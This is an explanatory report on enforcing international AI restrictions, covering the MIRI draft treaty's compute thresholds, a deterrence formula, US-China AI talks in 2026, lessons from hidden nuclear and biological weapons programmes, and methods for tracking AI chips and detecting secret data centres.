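# Enforcing international AI restrictions: verification, detection of secret projects, and public support for penalties

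## What it takes to enforce an AI restriction

An international AI restriction is an agreement in which governments promise to limit how they, and the companies under their authority, develop or use artificial intelligence. Enforcement means preventing, stopping or punishing breaches. It depends on verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether each party keeps its commitments. Governments have decades of experience with both in nuclear and chemical arms control, but they have hardly begun with AI. As of December 2026, no known international agreement places a binding limit on AI development, so most of the evidence on how enforcement might work comes from proposals, models and the record of older weapons treaties.

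### What inspectors can count

Developers need computer chips, algorithms, data and skilled people to build a modern AI system. During training, the chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The same chips can then run the model for users, which is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing capacity. Compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP.

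Chips are the easiest of these ingredients for an outsider to count, because they are expensive and specialised, come from a concentrated supply chain, and are needed in the thousands for frontier development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) base their scheme on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Skilled people are also fairly few. The MIRI team estimates that thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to frontier research, so a government could in principle list them, but the list would not show what anyone is working on. Data, algorithms and finished weights are even harder to track, because anyone who holds them can copy them.

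Counting chips would also become less informative over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given AI capability to a third each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a cluster one hundredth the size could train it just as quickly. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brought an estimated 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. For this reason, the MIRI draft restricts some research as well as hardware.

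### Caps, halts and bans on use

How hard a rule is to enforce depends a good deal on what it forbids. A cap on training compute sets a numerical limit, so two governments that disagree about whether a training run exceeded it can still agree on what evidence would settle the dispute: which chips ran, for how long, and on what workload.

A halt to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is different because it forbids a result. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for such a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development can proceed safely. Detecting superintelligence once it exists would be too late, so inspectors need a proxy they can measure earlier. Training compute is the usual candidate, though an imperfect one. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce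 dangerous capabilities, so they set their limits low.

A ban on a military use of AI restricts only what armed forces do with the technology and leaves states free to build it. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping reportedly reached an understanding of this kind in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), both leaders accept that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks. The two governments still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military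 AI* found no public explanation from either government of how compliance would be monitored. It is hard to see how outsiders could monitor it, because the same model on the same chips can advise a commander or replace one, and the difference lies in command procedures that armed forces keep secret.

### The MIRI draft as an example

The MIRI draft is a useful running example because it is unusually specific. It starts from the strong claim that superintelligence built on the current course would plausibly lead to human extinction. Many experts put the danger much lower, but readers who reject the claim can still use the draft to see what enforcing a strict limit would involve.

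The United States and China would lead the coalition and form the first Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The aim is worldwide membership. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years before the next competitor caught up.

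Two thresholds divide training runs into classes:

| Size of training run | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by coalition authorities |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is well below the compute used to train some existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10²⁴, both several times the limit. People could keep using existing systems like these, and the draft allows narrow applications such as self-driving cars, but nobody could train a new model on that scale.

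So that the thresholds don't depend on trust, a further rule bars anyone from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Rough arithmetic shows why the limit is so low. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half that speed, 16 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A small unmonitored cluster could therefore exceed the lower threshold undetected, but the prohibited range would stay out of practical reach as long as algorithms did not improve.

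The restrictions would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. They would not require anyone to destroy chips, so a state that expelled its inspectors would still own the hardware and might break out of the restrictions quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that dismantling existing chips and the supply chain could make such a breakout take a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips for safe uses, and rely on strong verification and on other governments' readiness to act.

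### From suspicion to penalty

Enforcing an AI restriction requires detecting a possible violation, identifying who is responsible, deciding how to respond and imposing a penalty. If any of these steps fails, the violator can escape punishment.

Analysts studying satellite images might notice a remote building that draws as much electricity as a large data centre but appears on no list of declared facilities. This is detection, and it raises only a suspicion. Attribution means establishing who controls the building and what happens inside. A ministry secretly training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP there would be committing a much graver offence than a company running existing models on unreported chips. The building might also be an aluminium works, which would make the suspicion a false alarm. Much of the proof may come from national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another without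 its consent, and the state holding that proof may be reluctant to share it for fear of exposing its methods.

Next, governments have to decide that the evidence is good enough and that they are willing to act on it. Under the MIRI draft, this could be awkward from the start, because a complaint against the United States or China would concern one of the council's two founding members. The draft reduces the problem by supporting each country's independent verification, so that neither has to rely on a joint finding. Finally, somebody has to impose the penalty and keep it in place. The responses in the draft range from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project.

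When a state breaks the rules openly, detection and attribution are trivial, so enforcement depends entirely on the decision and the penalty. Scher and colleagues say their methods for finding covert violations do nothing to prevent open ones.

### The deterrence condition

Penalties are meant to work mostly by anticipation. A government that considers cheating weighs what it would gain against what it can expect to lose, and economists have long described the choices of criminals in the same way. In simplified form, the threat of a penalty deters when

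p × c × L > G

where p is the chance that others detect the violation, c the chance that a penalty then follows, L the loss that the penalty causes and G the gain from cheating. Attribution belongs with detection in p; the decision and its execution belong in c.

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.8, c = 0.25, L = 100 and G = 30. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.25 × 100 = 20, which is less than the gain of 30, so cheating is worthwhile even though the violator will probably be detected. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 25, which is still less than the gain. With p still at 0.8, doubling c to 0.5 would raise the expected loss to 40, so cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

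A regime with good detection and weak follow-through gains little from still better detection. This does not mean that penalties matter more than detection in general. The two probabilities are multiplied, so if their values were swapped, improving detection would help more. Follow-through can easily be weak. If governments have an even chance of agreeing that a violation occurred, and then an even chance of carrying out the penalty, the probability that a detected violation is penalized, c, is only 0.25.

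The four terms in the condition affect one another, though the condition treats them as independent. A harsher penalty usually does more harm to the governments that impose it, through lost trade or a higher risk of war, so they may be less likely to go through with it. If doubling L to 200 caused c to fall from 0.25 to 0.1, the expected loss would drop from 20 to 16, and the harsher penalty would deter less. The calculation therefore has to account for whether leaders and voters would support imposing a severe penalty.

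The condition also leaves out false alarms. Compliance protects an honest government less if it might be accused and punished anyway. If f is the chance of a false accusation, the condition becomes (p − f) × c × L > G. With c at 0.5 and f at 0.2, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30, which removes the comfortable margin of the earlier case.

For AI, the formula's most serious omission may be time, because it assumes that the penalty arrives while it can still hurt. Scher and colleagues note that a superintelligence under its developer's control could confer unrivalled economic and military power, and a state that got that far might have little to fear from sanctions. Early discovery allows others to stop the project first, a benefit that p does not capture. Strategists distinguish between deterrence by punishment, which penalises an act afterwards, and deterrence by denial, which makes it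 likely to fail. Denial lowers the expected gain, G. If early discovery halved the violator's chance of success, G in the example would fall from 30 to 15, and the original expected loss of 20 would be enough to deter the violation.

G also depends on beliefs. A government that shared MIRI's view of superintelligence would see no gain in building it and would hardly need deterring. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would see a reason to cheat first, to avoid falling behind. The MIRI team expects this suspicion on both sides, with China and the United States each assuming that the other is hiding chips. Good verification can therefore reduce the temptation to cheat as well as the chance of getting away with it. p, c and L are also the would-be violator's own estimates, which may be badly wrong.

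### Where the US-China talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China, the two countries at the centre of the MIRI draft, are talking about AI, but their talks cover much less than the draft does. China's commerce ministry announced in September 2026 that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI within their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give the other.

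The two governments also differ on where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy director, rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*).

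The White House had promised the next exchange by November. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen by that deadline, but no report of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by early December, so whether the promise was kept depends on whether their meeting counts as an exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The meeting lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi used it to call for coordination against AI safety risks and for lasting human control.

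Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. The two were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither government has announced a cap on training, a duty to declare data centres or a penalty. Talks of this kind could still be a beginning, because Scher and colleagues propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. For now, the firmer restrictions between the two countries are those the US imposes alone. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

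## How hidden nuclear, biological and chemical programmes were found or missed

No government has yet had to search for a secret AI project that broke a treaty, so estimates of the chance of detecting one have to start from older weapons programmes. The table compares five of them.

| Programme | What the state hid | How long it stayed hidden | What gave it away | What inspectors had missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
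| Iraq, enrichment | Plants to make bomb-grade uranium | About nine years, to 1991 | A lost war, a defector and surprise inspections | Secret work at a site they visited, and two large plants elsewhere |
| Soviet Union, Biopreparat | Research and production for biological weapons | About 17 years, to 1989 | Defectors | Everything: the treaty provided no inspectors |
| Syria, al-Kibar | A reactor suited to making plutonium | About six years, to 2007 | Foreign intelligence | The whole site |
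| Iran, Natanz | A large uranium enrichment plant | About two years, to 2002 | An exiled opposition group | The plant, and years of earlier experiments |
| Iran, Fordow | A smaller enrichment plant inside a mountain | At least two years, to 2009 | Foreign intelligence | The whole site |

Routine inspections uncovered none of the five, largely because of what nuclear inspectors had the job of counting.

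### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states which have renounced nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. These checks, known as safeguards, resemble a financial audit. The state declares its material, plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, using seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For each period they calculate:

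material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero but rarely is, because no measurement is perfect and some material sticks to pipes and filters. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 8 kg.

That is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These figures are partly policy choices. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states are reluctant to pay for that.

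Inspectors also have to detect a diversion before the material can be made into a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state that already had the necessary workshops could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, but would need 3 to 12 months if it started from low-enriched uranium. The time allowed for detection should roughly match these conversion times, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors therefore visit the most dangerous material most often. They also look for tricks such as dummy fuel rods, false records and material borrowed from another plant for the day of the inspection.

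All of this applies to material that the state has declared, and until the 1990s the IAEA did little to look for anything else.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. From 1982, Iraqi scientists secretly worked on enriching uranium at the same centre. Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors who exposed the programme, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it eventually employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5–10 billion.

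The Iraqis relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, in which a powerful magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter and heavier isotopes land in different places. The United States had used the method in the Second World War and dropped it as inefficient. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reported that most experts assumed Iraq was using centrifuges. Export controls did not cover the equipment for electromagnetic separation. To avoid suspicion, Iraq ordered the huge iron magnet cores from European foundries in rough form and finished them at home.

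Tarmiya, the main production site, had no air defences or rows of fences to make it stand out from above, and its power came through underground cables. Eight of the 70 planned separators in its main hall were running when the Gulf War began in 1991. At full capacity, which Iraq might never have reached, the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Luck played a large part in the discovery of Iraq's secret uranium enrichment plant at Tarmiya. During the 1991 Gulf War, a US aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building there, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. The first team to reach Tarmiya could rule out a centrifuge plant, and the enormous electricity supply suggested that the plant used magnets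 to enrich uranium. A defector who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer made it much easier to work out the rest.

On 28 June 1991, inspectors arrived without warning at a military compound west of Baghdad. Guards refused to let them inspect it, but some of the team climbed a water tower and saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. They chased the convoy and photographed its cargo while Iraqi security men fired on them. Nine days later, Iraq's foreign minister gave the UN an account of what he called a "peaceful nuclear programme", according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry.

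Better accounting would hardly have helped. Iraq declared that its separators had produced about 1.3 kg of slightly enriched uranium, according to the summary in the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. That contained less than 70 grams of uranium-235, far below the significant quantity of 25 kg. Iraq was building a capacity that would have become dangerous within a few years, and inspectors needed to find the plant well before it had made much material.

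A lack of legal powers was only part of the problem. The IAEA could already call for special inspections of undeclared sites, but Davis and Kay write that it had never used this power, and that they knew of no treaty member asking it to do so in Iraq. The agency's leaders also had a policy of not working with intelligence services, so inspectors and the people with satellite pictures did not share what they knew.

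### Wider access, and the sites found later

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Under the protocol, a state reports more of its nuclear activities, from uranium mines onwards, and opens more places to inspectors. If the IAEA then finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use.

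Syria had not accepted the protocol, which is voluntary, when Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007. The building was a plain block in a desert valley, without the obvious defences and power lines of a nuclear site. US officials later released photographs taken inside it and said that North Korea had helped build it. IAEA inspectors first saw the site in June 2008, after Syria had cleared away the ruins. They found traces of uranium, but the agency took until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

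Iran had not accepted the protocol either when an exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz plant in August 2002. Iran answered that it did not have to report the plant yet, because its agreement required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA later found that Iran had also failed to report enrichment experiments over many years. Iran then applied the protocol voluntarily for about two years and stopped in 2006. It told the IAEA about Fordow in September 2009, only days before the American, British and French leaders revealed the site publicly, probably because it knew they had found it.

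None of these states was applying the protocol when its site became known, so the three cases provide little evidence of how well the wider access works. They do show how much depends on when a duty to declare begins. An AI agreement would have to specify whether a data centre becomes reportable when its owner buys the land, installs the chips or switches them on.

The system also places the fewest demands on the most powerful states. The five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at selected facilities under voluntary agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. An AI agreement between the United States and China would require both to accept more intrusion than they do for civilian nuclear material.

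### The false alarm of 2003

Twelve years after governments overlooked a real programme in Iraq, American and British leaders argued that the country had kept chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Their governments went to war, but the programmes no longer existed. Part of the nuclear case rested on aluminium tubes that CIA analysts believed were for centrifuges. Iraq had tried to buy them for artillery rockets.

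UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after four years away, and by March 2003 the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month. Kay, who had led the team that chased the trucks in 1991, took charge of the search for weapons. He and his successor found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

Iraq's earlier deceptions made the mistake easier to make. Analysts who remembered 1991 tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, and no inspectors were in the country between 1998 and 2002 to correct them. In the deterrence condition, this corresponds to a high value of f, the chance that an innocent party is accused. A state that has cheated before will find it hard to prove that it has stopped, and rivals could easily misread an unexplained order of chips as analysts misread the tubes. The inspectors'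 findings in early 2003 were much closer to the truth than the judgments of analysts abroad, which is a good argument for on-site inspections.

### Biological weapons, where nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no verification system because American and Soviet negotiators removed the provisions for one from an earlier British draft. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership decided to build a much larger programme based on genetic engineering (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

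Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the full complex as five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. The institutes did do some civilian work, and the same fermenters can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. At Vector, the main virus institute, only about 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though some colleagues surely guessed.

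Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak in 1979 killed dozens of people near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Then Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Spectator (1993) reported that his account confirmed the suspicions, and the Federation of American Scientists says it revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A second senior defector, Ken Alibek, provided more information in 1992.

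The follow-through remained weak even when detection had become almost certain. Soviet officials misled the American and British teams who visited the institutes in 1991. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later visits ended after Russia demanded matching access to American sites and prior agreement on a long list of rules. Zilinskas writes that senior Russian officials have since gone back to calling the programme defensive.

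Negotiators began trying to fill the gap in the convention in 1995, and by 2001 they had a 210-page draft protocol. Most participating governments were ready to work from it, but on 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information, according to International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), a US government release. The talks collapsed, and that December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process. A review conference then broke up on its last day, as Brugger reported in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The talks might have failed anyway, because several other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention.

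Mahley's first objection had some merit. Bacteria multiply, so a vial can become a large stock within days, and there is no useful threshold like the 8 kg for plutonium. An inspector who found a fermenter would still need to know what its owner meant to grow. But inspections can have value without a perfect test. Chemical plants are dual-use too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for declarations, routine inspections and "challenge" inspections at a member's request. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments had likewise left another strong power, the IAEA's special inspections, unused before 1991.

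### A model of the race between hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) distinguishes technologies that help a state build nuclear weapons in secret, such as 3D printing and AI that replaces scarce experts, from those that help others detect it, such as thermal satellites and automated analysis of trade records. Allison and Herzog expect the first group to improve smoothly, because companies develop it for profit. Detection tends to improve in steps, often after a crisis, as it did when the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led to the Additional Protocol.

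Their model gives each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and can rise to 120, while detection starts at 50. The gap is concealment minus detection, so it begins at −30, and it determines the chance that a secret programme is detected:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The 0.1 is a minimum, because there is always some chance of a defector or a lucky photograph. Allison and Herzog then assume one secret attempt somewhere in the world every 20 years, or 0.05 a year, and add up the attempts that would escape detection over a decade. In some runs, they let this rate rise as much as fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection, since more states might then take the risk. In others, they add a "moonshot" of three large, early improvements in detection.

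| Speed at which concealment improves | Undetected attempts in ten years | With moonshot | With extra attempts | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles in 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Doubles in 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Doubles in 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The chance of at least one undetected programme is 33% if the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.40, and 76% if it is 1.44. The moonshot works well when progress is slow or moderate, but hardly at all when it is fastest. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more by controlling the technology or reducing the motives for seeking a bomb than by buying better detectors.

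In the equations, the chance of detection falls sharply as concealment overtakes detection, from 98% at a gap of −10 to 12% at a gap of +10. The basic results therefore depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection. In the fastest scenario this happens after about 1.1 years. Each of the remaining 8.9 years adds 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045 undetected attempts, which gives the 0.40 in the table. The moonshot delays the point at which concealment overtakes detection only to about 1.4 years.

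The model mainly shows what follows from assumed starting scores and growth rates, and Allison and Herzog say it is not a forecast. The assumed rate of attempts is also uncertain, because they base it partly on a count of secret nuclear programmes discovered since 1991, which leaves out any that nobody found. They also write that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by their own equations the share of attempts that stay hidden would fall only from 90% to 85%, which cuts the risk by about 6%.

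The more useful lesson is that better detection helps little if it arrives after the crossing. This probably applies to secret AI projects too, although the model is not about them. Developers find more efficient algorithms all the time, while inspectors get new powers only when governments agree to grant them.

### Which precedents fit AI

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count and the closest to fissile material. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities serves much the same purpose as the IAEA's "significant quantity". But the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI capability. To maintain the same assurance, inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit or inspect more and more often, and Moore's account of the IAEA suggests that this would be very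 unpopular. Chips also leave no radioactive dust like that which inspectors collected in Syria, and the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work.

Electricity supply is a promising clue to secret AI projects, but analysts can misread it. The substation at Tarmiya in Iraq could supply 175 megawatts, about what 100,000 H100 chips and their cooling would need. Although a supply of that size is hard to hide from people looking for it, analysts who expected centrifuges did not recognise what it was for. Tuwaitha, also in Iraq, is the precedent for a different risk, that a government might run a secret project in an unreported part of a data centre that inspectors visit regularly.

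Al-Kibar and Fordow are better precedents for finding a smaller, purpose-built site. Foreign intelligence services found both, and the IAEA investigated afterwards. A treaty body for AI would probably also depend on member states for leads, and the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion would give it good reason to check them independently.

Software is more like biology than nuclear material, because model weights can be copied much as a new culture can be grown from a sample, and the same code can serve permitted and forbidden purposes. Nuclear inspectors at least have a definite claim to test, that no significant quantity of material is missing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how AI commitments might become similarly concrete and checkable, but caution that some methods for checking them are more mature than others.

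People may therefore be the best source of evidence about software, as they were for Biopreparat. But Pasechnik defected about 17 years after the Soviet programme began expanding, and an AI project might need only a year or two. It could also employ far fewer people than the 27,000 who worked on Iraq's bomb, leaving fewer potential defectors. Inspections of the software itself would face the objections Mahley raised in 2001, probably in a stronger form, because a company's model weights and training methods are among its most valuable secrets and governments increasingly treat them as military assets.

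## Finding hidden chips and data centres

A secret AI project could disguise its purpose, but it would still need many chips and somewhere to run them. Inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to their final site or search for the buildings that house them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) surveys ten methods and groups them by the access they require.

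| Method | Signal | Access needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | None | Disguised, underground or small sites |
| Energy monitoring | Heavy power demand | Grid data, possibly through espionage | Other industries that use as much power |
| Customs data | Unusual imports of chips or equipment | Trade records | Domestic production, older chips |
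| Financial intelligence | Large or odd payments | Cooperation from banks | Shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | First-hand accounts | None, though safe contact helps | Secrecy, small teams |
| Data centre inspections | Number, type and use of chips | Consent of the host state | Concealed hardware, false logs |
| Chip factory inspections | Type and volume of production | Consent of the host state | Undeclared factories |
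| AI developer inspections | Code, records, interviews | Consent of the host state | Work moved to an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Where each chip is | Cooperation from chip makers | Tampering, false locations, older chips |
| Chip-based reporting | Prohibited use of a chip | Cooperation from chip makers | Altered chip software |

Governments already use most of these methods for other purposes. The IAEA uses satellite images to help plan inspections, and New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. The two methods that rely on the chips themselves are the least mature. Wasil and colleagues explain how each method might work and how a violator might defeat it, but their survey is qualitative and gives no detection rates.

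### Following chips from the factory

A company such as Nvidia designs an AI processor, and a factory, or fab, prints it on silicon wafers. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips so that data reaches the processor quickly. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. Server makers install the units, and distributors or cloud companies take them to their final site.

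Few companies can do the early steps of AI chip production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 fabs needed to make AI chips. The most advanced processors require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Inspectors inside a fab could work out its maximum chip output by counting these machines and measuring the floor space.

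This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more promising than searching for data centres. Another is that an agreement would restrict chips, whereas more than 80% of data centre electricity went to other kinds of computing when they wrote. They also think a government that already had several thousand chips could hide the site housing them fairly easily. They still recommend monitoring both chips and data centres.

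*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes how the tracking could work. Each chip would have an identity number that is hard to fake, and inspectors would check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

Random sampling works well for detecting large diversions. If 1% of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If only 0.1% were missing, inspectors would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance. Some chips would be missing because they broke and their owners threw them away, so inspectors would need records of scrapped chips to avoid false alarms.

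A sample can reveal only chips that somebody once registered. It would not expose an undeclared fab, so production needs its own monitoring, and it would not cover chips sold before the agreement. By January 2026, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That estimate relies on financial reports and analysts' figures because companies often keep exact sales private. As the IAEA finds with plutonium, a small percentage error in a large inventory can be a large quantity. An error of 1% in the opening inventory of chips would be 150,000 H100-equivalents.

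### How China's own production changes the task

Most of the chokepoints in the AI chip supply chain are in the United States and countries friendly to it. China is building its own supply chain, in which Huawei designs the processors, SMIC manufactures them and CXMT makes memory. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s.

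Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's. That gap matters a good deal for commercial competition but would do little to make an inspector's job easier. If 1% of Huawei's output for the year went missing, inspectors would be looking for 8,800 H100-equivalents, 550 times what the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities.

HBM is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's production. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 show how the company gets around it:

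| Source of memory | Huawei chips |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from old stockpiles or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The exact mix is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, inspectors who tracked only HBM would miss half of the chips. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC uses an older type, and inspectors who counted only the newest machines would miss its fabs entirely. HBM will also become a weaker constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand.

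Chinese production could still be traced, because SMIC is still the country's leading fab company and making AI chips in volume takes large, specialised plants. But the Chinese government would have to let foreign inspectors into factories it regards as strategic, and a treaty body could no longer do most of its chip counting in Taiwan and South Korea.

Outside estimates of chip production differ so much that they are a poor substitute for inspections. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase over Huawei's 2026 production would be nearly four times Nvidia's output this year. Different base years and Nvidia's growth may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute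 Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using compute unless sellers check who their customers are.

### Chips smuggled to China in 2024

US export controls are the best available test of how well governments can track chips after sale, and the results for 2024 were poor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China that year, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

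CNAS reached these numbers with a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each uncertain input, such as the number of front companies or the size of an order, a range of plausible values, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and calculated a total each time. The model includes smuggling by shell companies, which buy small lots from resellers in other countries, and by front cloud companies, which buy large lots directly and pass on part of them. The result is an extrapolation from known cases, not a count of confirmed shipments.

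Two other kinds of evidence point to a similar scale. Six news outlets reported cases that together suggested tens to hundreds of thousands of chips, including one $120 million order of servers containing 2,400 H100s. The analysts also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They describe the listings as patchy and probably unreliable. The simulation drew on the news reports, so those reports are not an independent check on it.

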